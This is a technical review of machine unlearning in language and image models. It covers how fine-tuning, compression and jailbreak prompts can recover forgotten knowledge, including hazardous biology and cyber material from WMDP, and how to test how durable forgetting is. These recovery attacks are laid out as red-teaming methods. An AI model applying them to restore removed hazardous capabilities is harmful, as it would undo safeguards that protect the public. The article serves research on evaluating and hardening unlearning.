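# Keeping machine unlearning intact under fine-tuning: refreshed forget sets, anti-recovery regularisers and interleaved retention data

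## What machine unlearning changes in a model and how fine-tuning undoes it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without training a new model from scratch. One reason to do this is that Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require the erasure of their personal data. Copyright holders also object to models that reproduce their texts, and some developers want to limit their models' knowledge of how to make pathogens or attack computer networks. Deleting a document from the training corpus does not change a model already trained on it, because the document's influence remains in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

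After a model has been unlearned, developers and their customers usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset to teach it a task or a style. Fine-tuning often brings the forgotten knowledge back, sometimes even when the new data do not contain it. Researchers call this relearning.

### The two data sets and the usual objective

Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence or content the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples on which its behaviour should not change. Formally, the retain set is everything in the training corpus outside the forget set, but in practice it is a sample of that data or a substitute such as a collection of Wikipedia articles.

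Exact unlearning discards the model and trains a new one on the retain set alone. This new model, the retrained reference, is not trained on the forget set, so its behaviour is the standard for true forgetting. Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would take far too much compute, so nearly all the work concerns approximate unlearning, usually a short run of further training that should leave the model behaving as the retrained reference would. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the target as the output distribution closest to the retrained reference's among those a method can reach. The unlearning update is the difference between the model's weights before and after such a run, and its size and location in the network matter a good deal.

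The usual objective adds two terms:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

Minimising the forget loss makes the model worse at the forget set. The retain loss keeps the model's behaviour steady on other data. It either trains the model on retain-set examples in the ordinary way or penalises any change in its next-word probabilities from their values before unlearning. The constant λ sets the balance between the two losses.

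Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the forget-set text less probable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a drop-in fix for GA. NPO treats each forget-set answer as the rejected half of a preference pair and makes smaller updates once the answer has become improbable. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's internal activations. RMU trains chosen layers to map forget-set text to a fixed random vector, while a second loss term preserves their activations on retain-set text.

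GA minimises log p, where p is the probability of a forget-set answer. This loss has no lower bound, so a long enough run also ruins the model's output on everything else. To address this, NPO uses the loss (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the answer's probability before unlearning and β is a positive constant. As p shrinks, this loss levels off at zero and the weight updates become smaller.

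Two benchmarks recur in the literature. For one of them, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. No model can already know about these authors, so an experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the comparison model as one fine-tuned only on the retain set, so producing a retrained reference takes little compute. Maini and colleagues reported that none of their baseline methods unlearned effectively. Ren and colleagues point out that models easily lose freshly fine-tuned facts under any further training, so part of a measured drop on TOFU may be ordinary forgetting rather than an effect specific to the unlearning method.

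WMDP tests the unlearning of knowledge that a model picked up in its original training. It combines multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, with collections of papers and documents that serve as forget sets. The retain set is typically Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). A good method lowers accuracy on the WMDP questions while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For WMDP, a retrained reference would require repeating all of the original training without the hazardous material, which most researchers cannot do.

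### Recovery from data that lack the answers

By 2024 several groups had restored unlearned knowledge by retraining a model on the forget set. This doesn't show that the knowledge had survived unlearning, since the model may simply have learned it again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ruled out this explanation by choosing relearning data that left the answers out. They called recovery from such data benign relearning.

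Their TOFU experiment used GA to remove ten invented authors, 200 question-answer pairs in all, from Phi-1.5, a small language model. For each author they picked one book, fine-tuned the unlearned model only on pairs that did not mention it, and checked whether the model could produce the title again. In one example, the original model completed a list of an author's works with "Le Petit Sultan", and the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" instead. After fine-tuning on pairs about a different book by the same author, the model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. A second experiment, on Llama-2-7b, tried to recover the name Hermione Granger by fine-tuning on Harry Potter text from which every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" had been removed. On both data sets, the missing keyword returned in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been shallow. Recovery became harder the further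 the unlearning had run, and on TOFU it also declined after about 40 relearning steps, so the 70% figure applies only to conditions that favour the attack.

Hu and colleagues built a toy case to see why relearning works. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorise strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the strings until the pair never appeared, and then fine-tuned the model on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times per string, 17 relearning steps brought it back on 100% of test prompts. With three occurrences the figure was 23%, and with one it was zero. Relearning on English female names, with no "Anthony" at the end, brought the pair back on 20% of prompts, and relearning on gibberish did so on 9%. They explain that a forget loss lowers the probability of each word given the words before it, but leaves the association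 between one word and the next intact. Fine-tuning that makes "Anthony" likely again therefore also brings back "Mark", although no relearning example contains it.

Relearning from public articles that didn't contain the answers also led to recovery on WMDP topics, but there is no accuracy figure because a language model graded the free-text replies. With RMU, relearning worked when the test was multiple choice but failed when the model had to complete sentences, so conclusions about RMU depend on the question format.

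*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reviews several later confirmations of this finding. Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that fine-tuning on one part of a forget set restores facts from the part held back. Experiments on image classifiers found that most unlearned models regain the forgotten classes after fine-tuning on retain data alone. A retrained model does not, which shows that the fine-tuning data were not teaching the classes. The same paper extends the finding to knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as vectors and involve no language model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect in language models to sentence structure that the new data share with the forgotten text.

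Image generators behave the same way. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images brought erased concepts back, which they called concept resurgence. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, measured this for several erasure methods. They removed "golf ball" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on ten other concepts in turn, from golf clubs to piano keyboards, after filtering out any training picture that showed a golf ball. A classifier found golf balls in 98% of the original model's test images, in none after erasure with a method called ESD, and in 54% after the fine-tuning. The rate rose much less with two other methods, from 1% to 11% with UCE and from 0% to 4% with Receler.

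The golf-ball test shows only that UCE resisted that particular fine-tuning, not that it deletes the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that lightweight fine-tuning designed to reactivate erased objects restored them with high visual quality in both ESD and UCE models.

### Suppressed knowledge and small weight changes

The leading explanation is that unlearning mostly stops the model from expressing knowledge but leaves its representation, the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, usable. A later weight change can therefore restore the knowledge by undoing this suppression, with little need to relearn it.

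Before unlearning, a model's internal representations of TOFU questions are similar whether the questions concern authors to be forgotten, authors to be retained or authors it has never seen. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes an experiment in which GA moved the forgotten questions into a separate cluster, while the retained and never-seen questions stayed together. If the model had really lost the knowledge, the forgotten questions would have been close to the never-seen ones. The model also answered a retained question wrongly when it shared a prompt with a forgotten one. GA seems to have trained the model to detect forget-set material and answer badly whenever it appears. The survey also cites Hong and colleagues, who swapped activations and weights between models and found that fine-tuning-based unlearning acts mainly through coefficients near the output and hardly changes the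 stored knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalises this by separating the model's backbone, which computes hidden states, from its decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a secret can reduce the information about it in the output to nearly zero. But the information in the hidden states depends only on the backbone and, under the paper's assumptions, stays above a fixed positive bound however the decoder changes. A test of outputs can therefore fail to detect a secret that the model still encodes.

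Fine-tuning on other material can lift the suppression because training on one text also changes the probability the model assigns to related texts. After a small training step on one text, the log-probability of another changes by roughly the step size times the inner product of their gradients, which measures how far the two texts pull the weights in the same direction. Related texts pull in similar directions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this effect to explain benign relearning. In its account, fine-tuning can wear away the forgetting without a single deleted example if the new corpus is tied more closely to outputs that contain the forgotten knowledge than to outputs that do not. The derivation covers GA, NPO and their variants, but only for knowledge that the model learned through fine-tuning. It therefore applies to TOFU but does not prove the same result for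 WMDP, where the knowledge dates from the original training.

Researchers do not yet know how much of any given method's effect is suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressed behaviour, weakened internal knowledge and full removal, and places most gradient-based methods at the first level. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies relatives of RMU, calls the mechanism of unlearning controversial and concedes that its own methods may only mask knowledge. Benign relearning is strong evidence against full removal, but it does not by itself show whether the knowledge was only suppressed or partly lost.

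### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried to make that distinction by comparing a model's internals before unlearning, after it and after relearning. They call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning, on no more examples than the forget set contains, brings forget-set performance almost back to its original level, and irreversible if a large drop persists. They call it catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too. Of the four combinations, developers want forgetting that is irreversible and non-catastrophic.

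Their measures of internal change all compare two versions of a model on the same inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the main directions in the two versions, and PCA shift is how far the average activation moves from one version to the other. The mean PCA distance is the average of this shift over the layers. Centred kernel alignment scores, from 0 to 1, how similarly the two versions arrange the inputs relative to one another. Fisher information estimates how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

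None of these measures changed much after a single unlearning request on Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, with arXiv abstracts and GitHub code as data, and relearning on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. The more revealing runs applied GA to 100 requests in succession at different learning rates (training step sizes). The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

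| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Retain-set accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Mean PCA distance on forget set, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

All three unlearned models look ruined when judged by accuracy, but two were internally intact enough that relearning on the forget set restored everything they had lost. The third forgot the forget set permanently, but it also forgot the retain set, so its permanent forgetting has no practical use. The other methods could also be undone. For example, RMU at the middle learning rate lowered forget-set accuracy to 22.1%, and relearning brought it back to 78.5%.

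Xu and colleagues give a simple reason why accuracy is misleading. To first order, a small weight change alters the logarithm of an output probability by the gradient times the change. Near the output layer, that can be enough to stop the model from giving the right answer while the deeper layers stay the same. Larger changes spread over many layers compound and alter the representations themselves.

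The content of the relearning data made a large difference. In another GA run, which had reduced forget-set accuracy to zero, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set brought accuracy back to 67.3%, while the same amount of unrelated text had no effect. Unrelated text equal in size to the whole forget set brought accuracy to 65.7%, with retain data in between. Part of that 65.7% may be restored fluency rather than restored memory, because this model had lost its general competence along with the forget set, and almost any text will help such a model predict words again. Measuring how large that part is would require a retrained reference.

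The paper's main experiments never produced the desirable combination of irreversible and non-catastrophic forgetting, and fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to undo the forgetting. The closest result came from combining WAGLE, a technique that confines the update to the most influential weights, with GA and ordinary training on the retain set. Forget-set accuracy on Yi-6B fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Accuracy also recovered only a few points in similar runs on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. The paper calls this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is warranted because the relearning data came from unrelated text or half of the retain set, never from the forget set. "Non-catastrophic" is a generous description, since the Yi-6B model had lost 14 points on the retain set.

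The mean PCA distance predicted, before any relearning, which of the Yi-6B runs in the table would recover, but no single threshold works across models. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% from a distance of 40.4 after GA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned with NPO at a high learning rate, had moved by only 1.3 but regained just 43.6%, while gentler NPO runs on the same model regained 77% or more. A developer could use the measure to compare runs of one method on one model, but would still have to fine-tune the unlearned model to find out whether the forgetting holds.

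Three kinds of measure are meant to keep unlearning intact through later training. Anti-recovery regularisers add terms or constraints during unlearning that make later weight changes less able to restore the forgotten knowledge. Interleaving alternates training steps on retention data with forgetting steps, either during unlearning or during later training. A refresh repeats unlearning after later training, or at intervals during it, with the same forget set or an updated one.

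## Deciding what forgetting must survive, and testing whether it does

How durable unlearning has to be depends on who trains the model next, what data they use and whether the developer can still change the weights afterwards. A test of durability should imitate that later training. It also has to distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge the model learned during the test.

### Who controls the weights

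Unlearning is easiest to preserve when a developer updates its own model. The developer picks the new training data and can keep forget-set material out, so the main danger is benign relearning, for example during instruction tuning. It can use all three methods: regularisers, interleaving and refreshed forget sets.

Some providers fine-tune a model on data their customers upload, then serve the resulting model without releasing its weights. The provider controls the training procedure but not the uploaded data, and a customer may upload part of the forget set by accident or on purpose. The provider can filter uploads, cap the learning rate and the number of steps, mix its own examples into the run, and refresh each customer's model before serving it. The refresh adds an unlearning run and a test to every job, unless re-applying a stored unlearning update turns out to be enough.

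Publishing the weights rules out most of these measures. The developer cannot refresh the copies that other people have downloaded, and releasing a corrected version later does not withdraw the old one. Interleaving happens only if whoever runs the training chooses to do it. Protection then comes only from the forget set the developer chose before release, the regularisers it used and how much it changed the model.

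These differences determine the hardest test worth running. For a developer that trains only on vetted data, the most informative test is to fine-tune on samples of those data. A provider that accepts uploads from anyone, or a developer about to publish weights, should assume that somebody has part of the forget set and will try many training settings.

### Fine-tuning data and held-out facts

The basic test is to fine-tune a copy of the unlearned model and then ask it the forget-set questions again. The mildest version uses unrelated data, such as arithmetic problems, to represent ordinary customisation. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied RMU and another method, LLMU, to hazardous biology knowledge and found that even training on unrelated data restored almost all of the lost performance.

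A harder test uses related but permitted data, such as college biology for a model that should have forgotten how to enhance pathogens. The hardest test uses part of the forget set, which simulates someone who has some of the material and wants the rest.

In every version, the score should count only facts that the fine-tuning data neither contain nor imply. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that evaluations assume the forget and retain sets are independent. If their content overlaps, fine-tuning on the retain set may reteach the forgotten facts.

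Earlier researchers counted how many fine-tuning steps a model needed to relearn the forget set. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected that this count has no baseline, because nobody knows how many steps would show that the knowledge had gone. They built a test to address this problem.

Their design splits the forget set at random into two parts, T and V. The developer unlearns both, then the tester fine-tunes the model on T alone and scores it only on V. The facts must be independent, so that someone who knew all of T and the rest of the training data could not guess V. Training on T therefore cannot bring back the facts in V if unlearning removed them, but if unlearning only suppressed both parts through a shared mechanism, training on T tends to undo that mechanism and bring back V as well.

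Deeb and Roger also define removal formally, as I(U(θ); Y) = 0. Here Y is the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If this condition holds, a true answer of 1949 would not have changed the unlearned weights in any predictable way. High accuracy on V after training on T shows that the condition fails.

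They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that shared information. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, four for fine-tuning and one for scoring. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and scoring. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that it lowered retain accuracy by at most 5%.

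Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of facts. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they strengthened RMU on the event years until retain accuracy fell to 25%, fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the held-out facts.

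The results differed for facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. On a set of invented names and birth years, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but stayed below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, a weakness this test shares with TOFU. Developers concerned with knowledge from the original training should therefore not rely on a good result on invented facts.

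Two further experiments checked the test itself. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had never seen the invented birthdays on T, its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%, so T taught it little about V. They also built a model that certainly still held the facts, by training the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then freezing those layers and unlearning only in the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%. Before trusting a negative result, a tester can use both checks to confirm that the test does not teach the answers and can find hidden ones.

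### Training settings and the reference model

A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate may not recover knowledge that a stronger run would, and too high a rate can damage the model and lower its score. Deeb and Roger therefore tried six learning rates, from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the highest result.

Such a search matters most for models that developers have specifically hardened against fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one made with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. After a wider search than usual, they fine-tuned it to the same accuracy that the original model reached with fine-tuning.

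The retrained reference should go through the same fine-tuning, because it shows how much a model can learn from those data without any hidden knowledge to recover. *UNO* (2025) does this with image generators. After the same number of relearning updates, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained reference did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. The face results suggest that some knowledge survived. The digit results show resistance to relearning, but also that the unlearned models did not behave like a retrained one. The paper has no relearning results for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because training the reference from scratch would have taken too much computation.

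When a full retrain isn't feasible, *Position* (2026) suggests using the best available substitute and stating explicitly what it does and does not approximate. If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat that stage without it. Otherwise, the options include running a retraining study on a smaller model or using the strongest checkpoint from before the forget-set data entered training. The older checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned later, so it may respond differently to fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

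### Calculating a recovery score

A simple recovery score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

recovery = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

In an invented example, a model answers 65% of held-out questions correctly before unlearning, 30% after it and 58% after fine-tuning. Unlearning lowers accuracy by 35 points and fine-tuning restores 28 of them, so recovery is 28/35, or 80%. A reference model that never had the knowledge rises from 30% to 37% under the same fine-tuning. This 7-point gain equals 20% of the original drop and reflects ordinary learning, including any improvement at answering questions in that format. Subtracting it leaves 60% of the drop as the estimate of recovered knowledge.

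The subtraction assumes that learning and recovery are additive and that both models start from the same accuracy. Suppose the reference started at 45% because permitted texts reveal some of the answers. The unlearned model, starting at 30%, would then have lost more than it should, and part of its rise would only return it to a retrained model's accuracy.

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate uses a different scale, so results on the two scales are not comparable. If the original model in the example scored 65% after fine-tuning, their formula would give 58/65, or 89%, and even a model that stayed at 30% would score 46%.

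Small question sets make accuracy measurements noisier. Deeb and Roger estimate that their accuracies, from two runs of 157 questions, could be off by up to 5.5 percentage points. In the example, an error of that size in the final accuracy alone would change the recovery score by about 16 percentage points.

### What the choice of fine-tuning data reveals

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that includes relearning texts for three forget sets: the Harry Potter books, WMDP and a collection of facts about famous people. Each set has texts at three levels of relevance, none of which contains the answers. For Harry Potter, these are a paragraph about the character, general material on wizards and magic, and lorem ipsum, which is meaningless filler text.

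They score each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the original model's answer it repeats in the same word order. Some of their results follow.

| Forget set and method | After unlearning | After closely related text | After loosely related text | After lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GA | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP, GA | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
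| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning on text closer to the forgotten material usually restores more of it, so a test with unrelated data alone would understate the risk to a provider whose customers work in the same field. One exception is the famous-people data set, where loosely related text about car brands restored slightly more of the score lost under NPO than text about films and celebrities did. The paper describes gains from relearning across all data sets and methods, but fine-tuning on lorem ipsum lowered the famous-people score for all three methods tested.

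As in the runs by Xu and colleagues, some of the increase may come from restored fluency, because GA and NPO had left the WMDP model producing very improbable text.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, forthcoming, February 2027) compares twelve unlearning methods under two kinds of fine-tuning: 100 steps on the forget set in batches of four, and 250 steps on an unrelated task in batches of 32. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on the forget set generally restored more WMDP accuracy, although it processed only 400 examples, compared with 8,000 for the unrelated task.

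The ranking of methods depended on the fine-tuning data. GA-like methods, including NPO, generally held up better than RMU against training on the forget set, but NPO did worse than RMU against training on unrelated tasks. The reversal is clearest on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model. The figures are accuracy on WMDP questions, so lower is better.

| Method | After unlearning | After arithmetic problems | After judging whether one sentence implies another | After classifying the sentiment of film reviews | After forget-set text |
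|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 60% | 70% | 53% | 69% |
| RMU | 32% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 79% |

On these figures, RMU suits a provider whose customers fine-tune on ordinary tasks, but neither method suits a public release. For NPO, fine-tuning on one of the unrelated tasks undid as much of the unlearning as fine-tuning on the forget set. The last column mixes recovered knowledge with new learning, because the fine-tuning used the text that the unlearning had targeted and held out no facts for testing. The columns for unrelated tasks are easier to interpret because film reviews and arithmetic problems contain little information about pathogens.

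A fine-tuning test should also record what else the model can still do. The two unlearned Qwen models had similar MMLU scores, 72% for NPO and 76% for RMU. When they had to write out solutions to arithmetic problems, the RMU model solved 90% and the NPO model solved none. The damage didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores because those questions only require picking from given options. Hu, Kale and colleagues found more hidden damage by putting a forget-set question and a retain-set question into one prompt. On Harry Potter and famous people, the unlearned models' answers to the retain-set question then matched the original answers only a third to a half as well.

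Unlearning should be tested against compression as well as fine-tuning, because people who run published models often compress them by storing each weight with fewer bits. Fan and colleagues took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter text with NPO and compressed it to four bits per weight. Its score for remembered content rose from 2.1 to 30.3. The same compression had almost no effect on WMDP accuracy, so this test also needs to be repeated for each kind of forgotten material.

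### A strong score before fine-tuning

The unlearning method that forgets best won't necessarily be the one whose forgetting lasts longest under fine-tuning, so ranking methods by how well they forget can't replace fine-tuning tests, even though those tests take a lot of compute. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) provides a clear counterexample. Its method makes the model's next-word predictions uncertain on forget-set text and repairs the model's performance on the retain set before each forgetting step.

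The results on TOFU combine general usefulness and two measures of forgetting into one score from 0 to 1. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, BLADE scored 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 when it had to forget 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. The strongest competitor, PDU, scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80.

BLADE also withstood attacks that change only the prompt. Two jailbreak prompts, written to persuade a model to answer, recovered the forgotten answers in fewer than 3% of cases. But fine-tuning was more damaging. BLADE's combined score started higher than PDU's, yet one pass over the forget set reduced it by 69% on average across two model sizes and the three forget sets, compared with 61% for PDU.

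The gap between 69% and 61% comes from a single random seed, which isn't enough to rank them. The falls also don't measure recovery, because the fine-tuning used the same question-answer pairs that the test scored, and a retrained reference would have learned many of them too. The combined score also includes general usefulness, which fine-tuning can reduce for reasons unrelated to recovery.

A higher initial score also does not necessarily mean that a model is closer to true forgetting. The retrained reference scored only 0.66 to 0.68, because it still assigned some probability to the right answers and its replies shared words with them. BLADE scored higher by making the forgotten answers less likely than they would be in a model that had never seen them, so scores above the reference's measure stronger suppression.

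Toufikuzzaman and colleagues treat relearning as a stronger threat model than prompting because the attacker needs both the weights and the original forget data. However, an attacker does not need the weights when a provider fine-tunes on uploaded data, since any customer can submit the forget set. The data requirement matters more, because someone who already has every forgotten fact gains little from a model that can reproduce them. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set and testing on the rest would have shown how much an attacker with only some of the data could recover.

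### What a passed test leaves unproved

A model that shows no recovery has been shown to resist only the data and settings tested. Deeb and Roger say their test does not guarantee removal. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might leave the others hidden, and the model would pass with all its knowledge intact.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, produced a partial version of this. They divided a forget set into groups and unlearned them in stages, so that different mechanisms would suppress different groups. With RMU and three groups, fine-tuning on the second restored the third but not the first. A tester who scored only the first group would have reported success. Qian and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning on every combination of groups except none and all, and scoring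 the remaining groups each time. Three groups require six runs, and each added group roughly doubles the number.

They also found that passing the test in one format does not mean passing it in another. Fine-tuning on plain text restored more than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 5% for ordinary RMU. For the staged version, the average difference was 10% when they trained on later groups and scored earlier ones. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* also reports that relearning varies greatly with the format of the data, even when the information is the same. It adds that finding an efficient way to relearn depends on knowing the unlearning method and the forget data. The developer knows both and should use them in its own tests, because an outsider's attempt may fail only because the data was poorly chosen.

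Tests of held-out facts are also a poor guide to skills. Deeb and Roger note that it is hard to split the ability to write code into independent parts, one for training and one for testing. They removed skill-based questions from WMDP for the same reason. A model could therefore pass an unlearning test on facts about pathogens and still regain the ability to plan an experiment.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also proposes comparing the unlearned model's internal representations with those of a retrained reference and checking whether the remaining differences are random or follow a pattern. If the developer has such a reference, this could reveal traces that no fine-tuning run has yet recovered.

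Failed recovery attempts, however many, do not establish a formal lower bound on how long recovery must take. A developer can still report the fine-tuning data, formats, range of learning rates, number of steps and highest recovery across all runs, so that others know which attacks have not been tried.

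## Choosing and rewording the forget set

The wording of a forget set affects what the model learns to suppress. If every example asks for a fact in the same way, the model can lower the forget loss by no longer producing that kind of sentence while still encoding the fact. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that forget sets usually present knowledge in a single form, and that unlearning leaves the same knowledge largely intact in other forms. However, in *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), unlearning on answers to direct questions also suppressed the same narratives, though unevenly, under two other levels of prompt.

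The order of unlearning also matters, because unlearning the whole forget set at once can suppress all of it through a single mechanism that later fine-tuning undoes.

### Topic and sentence structure

In BLUR, fine-tuning on text closer in topic to the forgotten material usually restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that BLUR's design exaggerates the role of topic. BLUR made one pass over each text, so longer texts produced more weight updates, and it measured recovery only at the end, although recovery rises and falls during training. The paper repeated the experiments with GA and NPO, gave every text the same number of steps and kept the highest recovery score from each run. Loosely related text then often restored nearly as much as closely related text, and on Harry Potter even lorem ipsum restored about as much.

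To separate topic from sentence structure, the paper unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7b-chat and tried to recover their full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of authors in the retain set, so it shared the sentence structure of the forgotten questions but none of the people. The paper measured the similarity of two strings as

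similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one string into the other) ÷ (length of the longer string)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the forgotten questions, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23. Two measures based on grammar gave the same order.

In one comparison, relearning on questions about the forgotten authors recovered none of their names at any checkpoint over 47 steps, even though the questions contained the names. Relearning on name questions about other authors recovered 80% of the names after 23 steps. A retrained reference model recovered nothing with either set, so the relearning data did not teach the answers. Name questions also restored more than same-author questions after unlearning with NPO and with SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between matching the original model on the retain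 set and diverging from it on the forget set. Because there were only ten authors to forget, each recovered name changes the recovery rate by about ten percentage points.

The paper found a similar pattern for knowledge from a model's original training. It applied GA to Harry Potter questions, then fine-tuned the model on questions of the same form about other fiction, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday. This sometimes restored the Harry Potter answers to their quality before unlearning. Fine-tuning on a passage about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passage at least partly answered five of the ten test questions.

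Two measurements on the TOFU models help explain this. One compared the data sets' average last-token hidden states, and the other compared their average gradients. By both measures, the name questions about other authors were much closer to the forgotten questions than the questions about the same authors were. Fine-tuning on the name questions therefore moved the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have.

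The paper then split each forgotten answer into template words, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, the name itself. The ratio of the average loss on template words to that on keywords rose steadily during unlearning, so GA suppressed the phrasing more than the names. When given the opening phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Relearning on questions of the same form restores the phrasing, which leads the model to produce the name again.

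These experiments don't fully isolate sentence structure. The TOFU name questions resemble the forgotten ones in content as well as structure, since both ask for a person's name. Another test, on WMDP, replaced the key terms in a forgotten biochemistry passage with nonsense, and training on the result almost fully restored the forgotten information. But the altered passage still contained the enzyme's name and phrases such as "widely expressed", so some of the topic remained. The evidence supports treating structure as a separate cause of recovery, but it doesn't justify ignoring topic.

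### Paraphrasing the forgotten questions

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes syntactic diversification as a remedy, which means rewriting the questions in the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning. GPT-4o wrote several paraphrases of each question. The experimenters discarded any that changed the meaning or added information, and then any that resembled one another too closely. One question that began "What is the full name of the author" became a statement about someone born in Kuwait City, followed by "do you know who it was?" The answers kept their original wording. Average similarity between the forget set and the questions asking for other authors' names fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

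The main test used GA on the same TOFU task. With the original questions, relearning brought names back even after many unlearning steps. After 50 steps of unlearning with the paraphrases, no name returned at any point during relearning. The loss ratio settled near 1, so the model was suppressing names and phrasing about equally. Supplying the opening phrase recovered 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none at later checkpoints. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model, worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

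Paraphrasing also reduced the damage to other knowledge, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. Performance on the retain set was still low, at 0.31 with the paraphrases and 0.16 without them on a combined score from 0 to 1. Even with the paraphrases, the model assigned a probability of only 0.06 to correct answers about retained authors, so the run with no recovery came from a badly damaged model.

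This test kept the original TOFU phrasing in its relearning questions. It shows that paraphrasing protects against later data in that phrasing, but not whether it protects against later data that resemble the paraphrases. A developer who expects varied customer data would need to test that too.

Results with other unlearning methods suggest that paraphrases alone are not enough. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, unlearned 100 facts about five little-known historical topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with five paraphrases of each question in the training data. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase in a separate test set. The original model scored 76% under this rule.

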